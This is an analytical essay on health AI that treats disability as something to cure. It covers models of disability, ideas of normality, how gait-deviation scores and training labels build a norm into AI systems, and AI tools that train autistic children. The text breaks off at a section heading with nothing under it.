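# Health AI that treats disability as something to cure: the idea of normal behind it, its effects and the alternatives

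## What does it mean to treat disability as something to cure?

Health AI for disabled people includes software that diagnoses, trains, monitors or assists people whose bodies or minds work differently from most. Many of these products aim to bring the user closer to how a non-disabled person looks, moves, speaks or behaves. Scholars in disability studies, a field that examines disability as a social and political matter as well as a medical one, object that such products take typical bodies and behaviour as the standard and treat their users as defective. Other people, including many disabled people, reply that treatment helps and that they want it. Much of the argument depends on what each side means by "disability", "cure" and "normal".

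Autism, a developmental condition marked by differences in communication and in how people process sights and sounds, is a clear example because developers have written software for both the autistic and the non-autistic person in an awkward conversation. Nazarati, a tablet game whose Arabic name means "My Gazes", trains autistic children to make eye contact. The child sits with a therapist while the tablet's camera tracks the angle of the child's head. When the child faces the therapist for at least a second, palm trees or camels grow on the screen, a chime sounds and the child earns a star to exchange for a reward. The game later requires two seconds, then three. *The Effectiveness of an Augmented Reality-Based Early Intervention Program Using Interactive Games* (Saleh and AlAli, 2026) tested it with four autistic boys aged five to seven at a centre in Saudi Arabia. Over eight weeks, the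 boys' average eye contact in a five-minute observation rose from 2.0 to 5.8 seconds, and three of the four kept their gains three weeks later. The goal is older than the current wave of AI. Samsung's *Look At Me App* (2014) described an app with the same purpose and presented it as an answer to the shortage of hospitals and private institutions that treat autism.

NeuroBridge trains non-autistic people rather than autistic people. The user chats with Julia, an AI character who speaks directly and takes words literally, as many autistic people do. The user types a message, a language model offers three rewordings, and the user picks one to send. If the user picks a vague one, Julia asks what it means, and a side panel explains how the two read the same words differently. An advisory board of autistic people vetted the scenarios. In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) tested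 the program on 12 non-autistic adults from a university. Afterwards, all 12 described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". Most also judged Julia an accurate portrait of autism, which worried the researchers because users might accept a wrong portrait just as readily.

Schools have tried the same approach with younger people, mostly without AI. In *Applied Principles for Inclusive Practice in Neurodevelopmental Research*, Alyssa Alcorn describes Learning About Neurodiversity at School, a programme in which teachers explain to whole classes of 8- to 11-year-olds that minds differ. Its makers wanted to reduce the bullying that autistic and dyslexic children often face, according to Zahir, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluation of wider community support for a neurodiversity teaching programme*. Nazarati and NeuroBridge train different people because they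 rest on different accounts of what goes wrong between autistic and non-autistic people. Saleh and AlAli treat a lack of eye contact as a core deficit of the autistic child, so their game, Nazarati, trains the child. Haroon and colleagues hold that each side misreads the other, an idea known as the double empathy problem. Their program, NeuroBridge, trains non-autistic people because most earlier efforts had left the adapting to autistic people.

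### Impairment, disability and three models

An impairment is a difference or loss in how a body or mind works. Disability, as most campaigners use the word, is the disadvantage that may follow from it. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people, drew this distinction in a dispute with a group that campaigned for disability benefits. *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), by UPIAS and the Disability Alliance, defines impairment as lacking all or part of a limb, or having a "defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body". It defines disability as the restriction that a society causes when it takes little or no account of people with impairments. UPIAS gave the example of people who wear glasses. Their sight is impaired, but they are no poorer than their neighbours, because society does not exclude them as it excludes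 blind people or wheelchair users.

A model of disability is a general account of what disability is and where its disadvantages come from. The main models lead to different accounts of the same child. Ahmed (a pseudonym) was six when he joined Saleh and AlAli's study. He used about 30 words, could follow one-step instructions and liked tablets. Suppose he starts at an ordinary school and the other children leave him out of their games.

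On the medical model, Ahmed's exclusion comes from his autism. Professionals diagnose the autism and try to cure or reduce it, and on this model an eye-contact game is a reasonable part of that effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry observes that few people defend the model outright, but that doctors and philosophers often adopt parts of it without reflection.

The social model places the cause of Ahmed's disability in his school. A teacher thinks he isn't paying attention when he turns his head, and nobody has told the other children why he repeats their words. On this model, removing those barriers would end his disability, though he would still be autistic. UPIAS wrote only about physical impairments, and later activists extended the model to conditions like Ahmed's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two strands of the model that call for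 different action. If classmates mock Ahmed, he faces prejudice, and rules against discrimination are the natural answer. If lessons are designed only for pupils who talk, he faces a mismatch, and someone has to redesign the lessons.

The relational model attributes disability to both the impairment and the person's surroundings. Having only thirty words will hamper Ahmed in some situations however kind people are, such as when he needs to tell a stranger where it hurts. How much depends on who is there and what tools he has. The World Health Organization has used a definition of this kind since 2001. The American scholar Alison Kafer holds a more radical version, the political-relational model, which *Legibility* (Jain, 2023) presents alongside the other two. Kafer accepts that impairments matter to the people who live with them, and writes that she does not want to become more disabled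 herself. She adds that people drew the line between normal and deviant bodies and can contest it.

Critics of the social model say that it neglects the body. *Addressing ableism in healthcare* (Gooderham, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that it discounts medical reality, such as the difference that access to health services makes to disabled people. Defenders answer that the model only reserves the word "disability" for exclusion and never denied that impairments can hurt. The defenders read the 1976 text more accurately, since it describes disability as something "imposed on top of our impairments" and so accepts that impairments exist apart from disability. *Disability as Subordination* (Livesley, 2025) likewise finds that the social model commits its adherents to less than people often think. UPIAS was also not hostile to modern technology, which it credited with making it possible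 to employ even the most severely impaired people.

Choosing a model of disability does not settle what to do for Ahmed. Surgery or training may sometimes be the quickest way past a barrier that society created, and accommodating a difference with a purely biological cause may still be cheaper or fairer than removing it. The Stanford entry argues that an explanation of what causes a disadvantage points to a remedy only when combined with a moral judgement about who should bear the burden of change. So a developer who accepts the social model could still build an eye-contact trainer, but would have to justify making the child do the work.

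The models also influence the words people use. "People with disabilities" puts the person first and treats the disability as one attribute among several. "Disabled people" fits the social model, which holds that society disables people, and many activists prefer it as the name of a political identity. Gooderham and colleagues use both forms for these reasons. Many autistic people prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", and some Deaf people, who write the word with a capital to mark a community with its own language, do not regard themselves as disabled. "Disabled people" is more useful when the cause of the disadvantage is in dispute, because it does not describe disability as something a person has.

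### Five aims that people run together

"Treating" a disability can mean at least five things. The loss of a hand separates them cleanly.

| Aim | What changes | Example for a lost hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | The impairment goes away | A transplant gives the person a working hand |
| Prevention | The impairment never arises | A guard on the machine stops the accident |
| Symptom relief | Pain or distress eases; the impairment stays | A drug dulls pain that seems to come from the missing hand |
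| Typical appearance or behaviour | Other people notice the impairment less | A lifelike hand fills the sleeve but cannot grip |
| Accommodation | The task, tool or place changes | A keyboard layout suits one-handed typing |

One device can serve several aims, which is partly why people confuse them. What the developer counts as success is a good clue to the real aim. The Nazarati study's two main measures were seconds of eye contact and the number of times a boy looked up unprompted. Neither measures whether he felt calmer, learned more words or made a friend. These measures suggest that the game aims at typical behaviour, though it does not remove autism and its designers do not say that it does. Saleh and AlAli also justify this aim by citing research in which early eye contact and shared attention predict later language and relationships. That argument is respectable, but it treats eye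 contact as a means, so testing it would require following the children's language or friendships for longer than three weeks.

Critics use "curative" chiefly for efforts to cure disability or to make disabled people look or behave in typical ways. They object to the assumption behind these efforts. *Artificial Advancements*, an essay on technology and disability in The New Inquiry, describes cure as a one-way passage from a bad state to its opposite, which assumes that the present state is only a problem and that ending it is obviously good. Making a person pass as non-disabled rests on the same assumption, even though the impairment remains. Opinion is divided on prevention. Hardly anyone objects to safety guards on machines, but critics often apply the term to prenatal tests that lead parents to avoid having a disabled child.

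Criticism of treating disability as something to cure mostly does not apply to symptom relief and accommodation. Ashley Shew, a disabled professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, writes in *Addressing Technoableism* that some disabled people want help with pain or with one particular task, and that some are content with their devices and would just like easier repairs. Gooderham and colleagues, who write from within critical disability theory, say that the theory does not regard prevention, cure or rehabilitation as bad in themselves and leaves them to personal choice. The term "curative framing" is therefore useful when it refers to how a treatment is presented. An advertisement that shows a hand transplant as the end of a wasted life uses this framing, while a surgeon who offers the transplant as one option among several does not.

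### Four senses of "normal"

Treating disability as something to cure usually relies on an idea of the normal person. "Normal" can mean at least four things: common, working as the species typically works, ideal, or socially expected.

How common a trait is doesn't determine whether it is healthy. Christopher Boorse, an American philosopher whose account of health is still the one critics usually target, gave several examples. Red hair and type O blood are healthy, though in many places they are less common than the alternatives. Tooth decay and hardening of the arteries are nearly universal, but doctors class them as disease.

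Boorse's own proposal uses the functional sense. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) defines health as the ability to perform all the physiological functions typical of the species with at least typical efficiency. Disease is an internal state that pushes some function below that level, and a separate clause covers harms that the environment inflicts on everybody. A function is what a part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction. People are compared with others of the same age and sex, so the theory can call an adult who cannot walk unhealthy and a baby who cannot walk healthy. Roughly, someone's heart is healthy in its pumping if it is at least as efficient as the bottom of the typical range for their comparison group. Only shortfalls count, so an unusually strong heart is not a disease.

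Boorse holds that all this is a matter of fact and involves no value judgement. His critics object to the comparison group. Measurement gives e, and also t once someone has picked a group, but a different group gives a different t and perhaps a different verdict on the same heart. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend his claim that his account is free of values. The philosopher Ron Amundson goes further and denies that biology supports any notion of functional normality, a claim Boorse emphatically rejects. Kingma's objection is easier to accept than Amundson's, since one can grant that hearts have a function and still question who chose the group. Autism is harder to assess on Boorse's account because he left mental conditions out of the 1977 argument, where he considered it too controversial to apply the vocabulary of health to them, so one cannot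 simply apply his definition to eye contact.

The ideal sense describes a person who does not exist. In a 1987 passage that he quotes again in *Wakefield's harm-based critique*, Boorse writes of a "medically ideal (and nonexistent) human being", free of every pathology at every level. Ideals are also based partly on averages. Boorse cites the physician Lester King, who defined disease partly as a departure from an ideal and said that this ideal came partly from the statistical norm and partly from rare qualities that people happen to admire.

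Social expectations vary from place to place. Saleh and AlAli note that some Middle Eastern cultures may take a long direct gaze as disrespect, so the behaviour that their game rewards could count as rude in some situations the boys will meet. Expectations also shift with recent experience. In *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) had 30 non-autistic adults chat with a simulated autistic flatmate who was upset because Thai food had replaced his usual Friday pizza. Half of them had a coaching program that explained what the flatmate might be feeling. Before and after the chat, everyone rated two statements, one of which was that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people adapted to typical social rules. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with that statement fell by 0.63 in the coached group and rose by 0.30 in the uncoached group. This is weak evidence, because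 each group had only fifteen people and the study measured the change with two questions straight after the chat. Still, the statement expresses the normalcy assumption very directly, and twenty minutes with the software seems to have reduced agreement with it in one group and increased it in the other.

An argument for an eye-contact game can shift through all four senses: most children look at whoever is speaking to them, so looking is normal; a child who looks less therefore has something wrong with him; he would be better off without that problem; so the game should reward him until his gaze satisfies his teacher.

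Every step needs evidence beyond the word "normal". Red hair is rare but is not a malfunction, so someone has to establish that a short gaze fails to do something that a longer gaze does. The research on language that Saleh and AlAli cite is evidence of that kind. They also cite a rival account, in which autistic children look away because direct gaze is stressful and looking away calms them. If that account is right, looking away already helps the child, and training may take that help away. The next step, from malfunction to being better off without it, fails even on Boorse's account. He says that judging something a disease neither implies nor follows from judging that someone needs treatment, and he gives the example of sterility, which parents of large families might welcome in a world without contraception. The teacher's satisfaction may have more to do with local manners than with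 the child's welfare.

Critics of medicine can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that, because people drew a line, nothing bad lies beyond it. In Boorse's example of blood pressure, a textbook set the upper limit for the lower reading at 95. People chose that limit, but such a limit can reflect higher rates of illness and death above it.

### From the average man to the norm

Much of the history of confusing the average with the ideal lies in nineteenth-century statistics. Astronomers knew that repeated measurements of a star's position form a bell curve around the true value, and they treated the deviations as error. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, applied such methods to people. In an 1835 book he introduced the "average man", a figure with the mean height, weight and even moral habits of a population. He later found the bell curve in the chest measurements of several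 thousand Scottish soldiers. He interpreted it as astronomers did, treating the average man as a kind of model and every actual soldier as a slightly faulty copy.

Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, admired Quetelet's curve but did not share his regard for the average. A genius is as far from the centre of a bell curve as a person with a severe intellectual impairment, and Galton did not want to count genius as error. He instead ranked people from lowest to highest and divided the ranking into quarters, which made the top the ideal instead of the average. His eugenics was a programme to move populations up such a scale through breeding.

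The American literary scholar Lennard Davis connected these ideas in *Enforcing Normalcy* (1995). He points out that "normal", in the sense of conforming to a standard, entered English only around 1840. He argues that Europeans had previously compared bodies with an ideal, such as the goddess in a painting, which no living person could match, so nobody stood out for falling short. Most people do meet a norm, however, and those who do not become deviants. Davis concludes that the problem is how societies built the norm, not the disabled person. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, extended this argument to machine learning in a 2019 report.

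The Stanford entry also dates the general concept of disability to the nineteenth century, when scientists sorted human variation into the normal and the abnormal. But it notes that philosophers had listed some of the conditions in that category among life's hardships long before then, so Davis's history gives no reason to think that statisticians invented the hardship along with the norm.

### Cure as the only future

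To explain why people are still attached to the norm, disability scholars usually begin with ableism, a word that came out of the British and American disability movements of the 1960s and 1970s. In *Home Care Technology Through an Ability Expectation Lens*, Wolbring and Lashewicz (2014) describe ableism as the step from finding an ability desirable to treating it as essential. For example, most people would like to be able to walk, but it is ableist to conclude that a life without walking cannot be a proper one.

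Robert McRuer, an American literary scholar, calls the resulting pressure "compulsory able-bodiedness", a phrase he modelled on Adrienne Rich's "compulsory heterosexuality". In *Crip Theory* (2006) he argues that able-bodiedness is treated as the natural state, so disabled people are repeatedly asked, in different forms, whether they wouldn't rather be able-bodied, and are expected to say yes. "Crip" is an old insult that activists have reclaimed. *Cripping AI* (2026) uses "to crip" to mean exposing the norms built into a technology and reimagining it with disability at the centre.

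Kafer's *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013) looks at the futures people imagine for disabled people. In the stories she examines, a good future has no disability, and a disabled person's life amounts to waiting for the cure. She calls this the "curative imaginary", a way of thinking in which people expect intervention and cannot imagine anything else.

One objection to McRuer's account is that many people want to be cured without anyone compelling them. The account traces every such wish to social pressure, which leaves a disabled person no way to want treatment and be believed. Kafer avoids this problem. She says that wanting a cure for oneself need not conflict with disability rights, and she criticizes the assumption that everybody must want one. Eli Clare, a disabled writer, works through the same tension in a book about cure. Kafer's position is more defensible than McRuer's, and evidence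 could also bear on it, since one can check whether a product leaves room for users who do not share its goal.

Shew extends the criticism to technology with the term "technoableism", the habit of praising a device for "empowering" disabled people while implying that they ought to be as non-disabled as possible. Her standard example is the news story about an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves a paralysed person's legs. She quotes the blogger Bill Peace, who complained that such stories lead the public to believe that every paralysed person's one goal in life is to walk. Reporters rarely ask the wheelchair user whether walking is a priority. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) applies the concept to AI and, following Shew, finds that systems are presented far more as fixes for individual limitations than as ways of dealing with social or physical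 barriers.

Shew objects to the story told about devices for disabled people, but she fiercely defends some of the devices themselves. One is an experimental brain implant that warned an Australian woman with severe epilepsy before a seizure. It did not cure her epilepsy or change how she looked, but it let her plan her days and drive again. Then the company ran out of money and advised users to have their implants removed. Surgeons took hers out, although she had pleaded to keep it.

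## How does an idea of the normal body get into an AI system?

Developers build most health AI with machine learning. They collect examples, attach an answer to each one, and let a program adjust itself until its own answers are close to those. They also decide what problem the program addresses, who it compares people with, who supplies the answers, which errors matter, what counts as success and what the user sees. An idea of normal can enter through any of these decisions, often as a default that nobody discussed. Walking is a useful example because clinics already score disabled people's gait against a norm, and developers now train AI on those scores.

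### Stating the problem

A team decides a good deal about an AI system before collecting any data. To find out how much, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues designed the same two tools on paper three times in *Definition drives design* (2022), once each under the medical, social and relational models of disability. One tool helps a patient and a clinician set priorities for care. The other searches the evidence in an application for disability benefits and shows the relevant parts to a human assessor. The imagined patients and applicants had spinal cord injuries and used wheelchairs or other mobility aids.

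| Tool | Model | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Medical | Medical records, body and home sensors, reports of symptoms | Evidence of impairment, to guide treatment |
| Care | Social | Medical records and sensors, plus reports of barriers and images of the surroundings | Particular barriers, to guide the choice of devices and changes to places |
| Care | Relational | Records of health and social services, evidence from advocacy groups, reports of support | Gaps in support, matched to services |
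| Benefits | Medical | Medical records, application forms, expert assessments | Medical evidence matched to the eligibility rules |
| Benefits | Social | Assessments of daily activity, sensors, medical records, reports of barriers | Barriers to work and daily life that benefits might offset |
| Benefits | Relational | Service records, social workers' assessments, reports of support | Resources the person lacks and money could supply |

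A wheelchair user might work in an office up a flight of stairs. The medical version of the benefits tool would pick out her spinal injury, and the social version would pick out the stairs. The relational version might pick out her lack of a personal assistant.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues built none of these tools, and they chose models that differ sharply, so their exercise shows that a definition can change a design but not how often this happens. Their remarks about data explain more. If a hospital records diagnoses but not barriers such as stairs, nobody can build the social version from its files. A team that starts from that hospital's data will produce a medical tool, even if nobody on the team believes in the medical model. The customer can have the same effect, since an agency that awards benefits for impairments may refuse to pay for a tool that identifies anything else.

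According to *Summary measures for clinical gait analysis*, a review of scores for walking, clinicians wanted a single measure of the "quality" of a person's gait. The review lists several uses for such a measure, including tracking changes over time and quantifying how far someone's gait departs from normal. Quality is different from normality, because an unusual walk can still serve a person well. The scores that clinics adopted mostly measure normality. *Evaluation of Measures of Gait Symmetry and Normality* calls one early score, the Gillette Gait Index, a "normality index".

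### Choosing the reference group

The best-known successor is the Gait Deviation Index (GDI), which Schwartz and Rozumalski (2008) introduced in *The gait deviation index*. A laboratory sticks reflective markers on a person's body and films the person walking with several cameras. Software then works out nine angles of the pelvis, hip, knee, ankle and foot at every 2% of a stride, which makes 51 moments and 459 numbers. Schwartz and Rozumalski found that 15 underlying patterns of movement were enough to reconstruct those numbers with 98% accuracy, so 15 values can describe a person's walk. The index depends on the distance, *d*, between those values and the average for a reference group of typically developing children:

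GDI = 100 − 10 × (ln *d* − *m*) / *s*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *m* is the average of ln *d* among the reference children, and *s* is the standard deviation of ln *d*, which measures how widely those children vary. The average reference child scores 100, and each 10 points below 100 is one standard deviation.

A score of 100 marks the usual difference between a typical child's walk and the average for typical children. A child who matched that average perfectly would have a distance of zero and an infinitely high score. Like Quetelet's average man, this child is the standard for everyone, but no laboratory has measured one.

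The GDI also ignores whether a departure from the average helps or harms the person walking. Swinging a leg outwards to save effort lowers the score as much as an equally large departure that does no good. Boorse counted only shortfalls in function as disease, but the GDI counts every departure from the average. It therefore measures how typical a walk is, although Schwartz and Rozumalski present it as an index of "gait pathology". Later versions change the calculation but still compare each walk with a norm. *The Gait Profile Score and Movement Analysis Profile* (Baker, McGinley and colleagues) returns to the underlying difference from typical gait, and *The functional gait deviation index* uses newer statistics to measure distance from the average of healthy subjects.

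The reference group can be small and local. Gagnat, Brændvik and colleagues (2023), in *The relation of energy cost of walking with gait deviation*, compared children in Norway with 26 typically developing children from their own laboratory. In *Children with Cerebral Palsy Have Similar Walking and Running Quality*, one American centre used 25. Laboratories place markers differently, so using a local group cancels out some of the error, but it also makes "normal" depend on which children were available.

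*The Gait Deviation Index Is Associated with Hip Muscle Strength*, a study of people with severe hip osteoarthritis, shows how much the choice of reference group can matter. Its researchers first scored 20 able-bodied participants against the original reference children. The participants averaged 94.4, more than half a standard deviation below the normal score of 100, though they had no known walking problems. The researchers then made these 20 people the reference group, which raised their average to 100. That 5.6-point shift is larger than the 5 points that some researchers treat as a meaningful improvement in a patient.

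Sometimes researchers use a comparison group that a software manufacturer chose. *Effects of a 12-week Tai Chi program on postural stability* tested an exercise class for older adults who were becoming frail. It used commercial software to calculate their Gait Deviation Index (GDI), which compared their walking with the manufacturer's built-in data from healthy people.

Setting a cut-off between normal and abnormal is another decision. *Persistent Effect of Gait Exercise Assist Robot Training on Gait Ability*, a study of robot-assisted walking practice after stroke, scores several gait patterns so that healthy people average 50 on each, with a standard deviation of 10. It counts any score below 30 or above 70 as abnormal. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of them fall outside that range on any one pattern, and about 28% would fall outside it on at least one of seven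 unrelated patterns.

### Writing the labels

A machine-learning program learns to reproduce its labels, so it also learns any norm built into them. In *Deep neural networks enable quantitative movement analysis using single-camera videos*, Kidziński, Yang and colleagues (2020) wanted to replace the expensive gait laboratory with one ordinary camera. They used 1,792 videos of 1,026 patients from a children's hospital in Minnesota. Existing software located the joints in each frame, and a neural network learned to predict, from about 15 seconds of walking, the Gait Deviation Index (GDI) that the hospital's laboratory had calculated for the patient. On visits held back from training, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the laboratory's scores, where 1 would be perfect, and missed by 6.5 points on average.

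All 1,026 patients had cerebral palsy, a condition that affects movement and results from injury to the brain around the time of birth. No typical child appeared in the videos, yet the network learned to rate each patient by distance from typical children, because the labels it was trained on already included that comparison. The norm entered through the labels even though everyone in the training data was disabled. Critics of AI often look for bias instead in who is missing from the data.

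Kidziński and colleagues also trained networks on two other labels from the same hospital. One was a clinician's rating of what a child can do, based on how the child sits, moves from place to place and uses mobility aids. The network predicted the rating correctly 66% of the time and was never wrong by more than one level. The other label was whether the child later had surgery on several parts of the legs at once. Given one child who had the operation and one who did not, the network picked out the one who had it about 71% of the time. Kidziński and colleagues caution that decisions about this surgery are subjective and depend on the clinic. So a similar video could yield a child's distance from typical, a description of the child's abilities or a forecast of whether surgeons in Minnesota would operate, depending on which label the developers chose.

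Other labels carry norms less obviously, as when a transcriber leaves out the repetitions in stuttered speech. The choice of labels also arises in recent work, such as the automated assessment of walking for people who have had a stroke that Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed in *Deep Learning–Based Automated Clinical Gait Assessment From Kinematic Data*.

### What training rewards

Training usually rewards a program for being right on average. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips of wheelchair users, and in ten of them the person travels backwards. A program that always predicts forward travel is right 99.9% of the time. If the developer collects ten times as many clips in the same way, about 100 will show someone travelling backwards, and the program will still be right about 99.9% of the time.

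Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, describes a friend, Adam, in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017). Adam has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, craning his neck to see behind him. He goes faster than most pedestrians. At crossings, he risks a well-meaning stranger grabbing the chair, turning it round and pushing him back onto the pavement.

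Treviranus later tested several AI models designed to guide self-driving vehicles on footage of a friend who moves this way, and all of them would have run the friend over. *Disability, Bias, and AI*, the AI Now Institute's report (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), quotes her account. She was told that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she tested improved versions, they made the same decision "with greater confidence". She presumed that the models had learned from the average wheelchair which way wheelchairs go.

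Whittaker and colleagues use this test to support a general argument about AI. They write that a system that classifies things has to decide whether each new case fits its model or is an outlier. They connect this with Davis's history of the norm and argue that AI reproduces the division of people into normal and abnormal. Treviranus makes an equally broad claim in her slides for Funktionsrätt Sverige's *Artificial intelligence that does not discriminate* (2019). She finds the same pattern in all AI based on population data and traces it to Quetelet's average man.

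The test is an anecdote, however. The account does not identify the models or their training data, and Treviranus offers her explanation as a guess. It is a good guess, since a program trained for average accuracy improves its score very little by learning from ten clips in 10,000. But being an outlier leads to harm only if the system handles outliers badly. Engineers could make a vehicle brake whenever it cannot tell which way something is moving. They could also deliberately collect footage of unusual movement and penalise errors on it more heavily. Treviranus is more hopeful in her 2017 article than Whittaker and colleagues' use of her test suggests. She blames the habit of "cleaning" outliers out of data, and argues that systems which learn from unusual cases cope better with the unexpected.

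### What counts as success

A program that predicts the Gait Deviation Index (GDI) only reports how far a person's gait is from the nondisabled average. If developers reward a system for raising the GDI, they treat that distance as something to eliminate.

Lena, a hypothetical 14-year-old with cerebral palsy, has a Gait Deviation Index (GDI) of 75, two and a half standard deviations below the typical average. An AI system trained to raise her score adjusts a powered brace on her legs. After three months she scores 85, one and a half standard deviations below the average. *Exploring the Acute Effects of Stimulating Different Muscle Combinations*, which tested electrical stimulation of children's leg muscles as they walked on a treadmill, treated moving closer to typical children as improvement and counted a gain of 5 points as clinically meaningful, half of what Lena gained. But her new posture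 takes more effort, and she now has to rest after 400 metres instead of 600.

The system has made Lena's joint angles more like those of the reference children, which is all its developers designed it to do. None of the 459 numbers used to calculate the score measures her breathing, her pain or how long she can keep going.

Her doctors might reply that a more typical walk is usually easier, and there is evidence for that. Gagnat and colleagues measured the oxygen that 40 children with cerebral palsy used while walking for five minutes. After allowing for height, each extra point of GDI was associated with using 0.07 joules less energy per kilogram per metre. A ten-point difference would therefore correspond to about 14% of the children's average energy use. The hip osteoarthritis study also found an association between the GDI and patients' own reports of how they were doing. But both findings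 compare different people, and Lena wants to know what will happen if her own walk changes. Gagnat and colleagues say they cannot be certain that improving a child's gait would make walking easier. Most of the children in their study had the mildest form of the condition.

A study of one operation supports that caution. Children with cerebral palsy often have spasticity, a stiffness that makes muscles resist being stretched quickly, and doctors suspected that it made walking tiring. Surgeons can reduce it by cutting some of the nerve fibres that enter the spinal cord. *Energy consumption does not change after selective dorsal rhizotomy* (Zaino, Steele and colleagues, 2020) compared 101 children who had this operation with 101 similar children who did not. Spasticity fell by 42% with surgery and by 20% without it. The energy the children used in walking fell by 12% with surgery and by 7% without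 it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect, because more of the children in the second group had other leg surgery or injections in the meantime, and it concerns spasticity, not the GDI. Still, the operation succeeded on the clinical measure but made no clear difference to the effort of walking, even though fatigue is among the most common complaints of these children and their families.

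Lena could instead choose her own aims and weight each one by how much it matters to her. The table shows her progress towards each aim as a percentage and combines the percentages using those weights.

| Lena's aim | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 800 metres without resting | 50% | 600 m (75%) | 400 m (50%) |
| See friends after school four days a week | 30% | 2 days (50%) | 1 day (25%) |
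| Get through five school days without stumbling | 20% | 3 days (60%) | 5 days (100%) |
| **Score out of 100** | | **64.5** | **52.5** |

Her GDI has risen by 10 points, but her own score has fallen by 12. The brace did help with stumbling, and a girl who cared mostly about that would call it a success. If stumbling had 80% of the weight and each of the other aims had 10%, the score would rise from 60.5 to 87.5. A girl who wants to walk like her classmates could even include the GDI among her aims.

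With a score of this kind, researchers cannot easily compare patients who have chosen different aims, people may set themselves easy targets, and a small child cannot choose at all. The score could also miss slow harm. If Lena's old walk were wearing out her knees, her own score would not show it for years. That would be a good reason to measure her knees and tell her about the risk so that she could weigh it, but it would justify using the GDI only if the GDI predicted the damage.

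### What the user is told

Feedback turns a measurement into advice. If Lena's brace came with an app that displayed 85 in green, the app would signal that she was doing well while she was finding it harder to get to school. She might blame herself for being tired. The eye-contact game Nazarati likewise rewards a child for facing the therapist, whether or not the child understood what the therapist said.

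Home monitoring adds measurement error. When Kidziński and colleagues estimated the change in a patient's Gait Deviation Index (GDI) by comparing two video predictions, the estimate's correlation with the real change was only 0.40. Using a laboratory measurement as the starting point raised it to 0.59. A family tracking the GDI on a phone would often see changes caused by measurement error rather than by the patient's gait.

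People also change their behaviour to satisfy a system. Whittaker and colleagues discuss the "reverse Turing test", in which a person has to prove to a machine that they are human. They report that Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, has rejected disabled workers for working more slowly than average. The people who posted the tasks used speed to catch spammers. They may have had no view about disability, but they still ended up treating the average worker's pace as a sign of being a person.

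In hospitals, a model's output often goes to someone other than the patient. *Health AI poses distinct harms and potential benefits* (Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman, 2025) discusses models that estimate how frail a patient is from signs such as walking speed, grip strength and rate of speech. A person with a lifelong impairment may walk and speak slowly but be in excellent health. If the model rates that person as too frail for an operation, the surgeon may not offer it. The estimate can then enter the medical record, where an insurer may rely on it. Binkley and colleagues add that patients may never learn that a model made a prediction about them.

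### Would more data help?

Whittaker and colleagues conclude from Treviranus's test that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. They argue that more data reinforces the norm at the centre of the system and pushes everyone else further from it. The arithmetic of the wheelchair clips supports this argument if developers add more of the same data, but not if they look for the people they have missed.

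One way to judge the claim is to imagine that a developer had perfect data. A vehicle would then predict Adam's path correctly and stop for him. It was always meant to avoid hitting people and had failed to do so, so footage of people like Adam helps it do what it was built for. The video system for walking would measure Lena's GDI, her distance from typical children, more exactly. A brace trained on that measurement would push her gait towards theirs more efficiently, but she would still be tired.

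Whittaker and colleagues make a stronger argument about the practical limits of data. Disability covers a vast range of conditions. Many are rare or invisible, and some come and go within a day. Nobody can film every way of crossing a road, and trying to would require extensive surveillance of disabled people. This suggests that more data will reduce failures of recognition but not end them, and that a vehicle must also respond safely to things it does not recognise.

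Whittaker and colleagues make a stronger argument about the purposes of AI. They observe that much of the AI aimed at disabled people implicitly promises to make them more like non-disabled people, and one of their examples is training autistic people to make eye contact. Their example of Ava, an app that turns speech into text so that deaf people can follow a conversation, is less convincing. They object that it treats deafness as the hindrance, when hearing people could learn to sign. But captions change the conversation rather than the deaf person, so Ava is an accommodation, though not the one that every Deaf person would choose. More accurate captions would help its users in a way they have chosen.

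Frailty scores can misjudge disabled people who walk slowly, and more data may only partly fix this. Binkley and colleagues attribute the error to the wrong assumption that slow walking means the same thing in everyone, not to incomplete data. Yet one remedy they propose is to adapt general models with smaller sets of records from disabled patients. A model could learn from these records that a slow walk is weak evidence about the heart of someone who has always walked slowly. This should work where the records are sound, but some disabled patients died because doctors denied them treatment they needed. A model trained on records of such deaths would predict high death rates for disabled people, and more of the same records would make it more confident in that prediction. Correcting it would take information about which patients had received the treatment, so that the model did not attribute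 deaths caused by a lack of treatment to frailty.

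## What do AI tools for autistic people try to change, and do they work?

Nazarati, the eye-contact game, is one of many AI tools designed to teach autistic children social skills. Others are robots, smart glasses or talking toys.

| Tool | How it works | What researchers have mostly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training robots | The robot sets a social task, gives hints and praises the right response | Shared attention, imitation, turn-taking, eye contact |
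| Emotion-reading glasses | A camera films another person's face, and software tells the child which emotion it shows | Ratings of the child's social behaviour |
| Robots built on language models | The robot makes up conversation and exercises as it goes | Specialists' opinions of the robot |

All of these tools are designed to change the child. The glasses, for example, interpret a parent's facial expressions for the child but not the child's for the parent.

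### The therapy behind the tools

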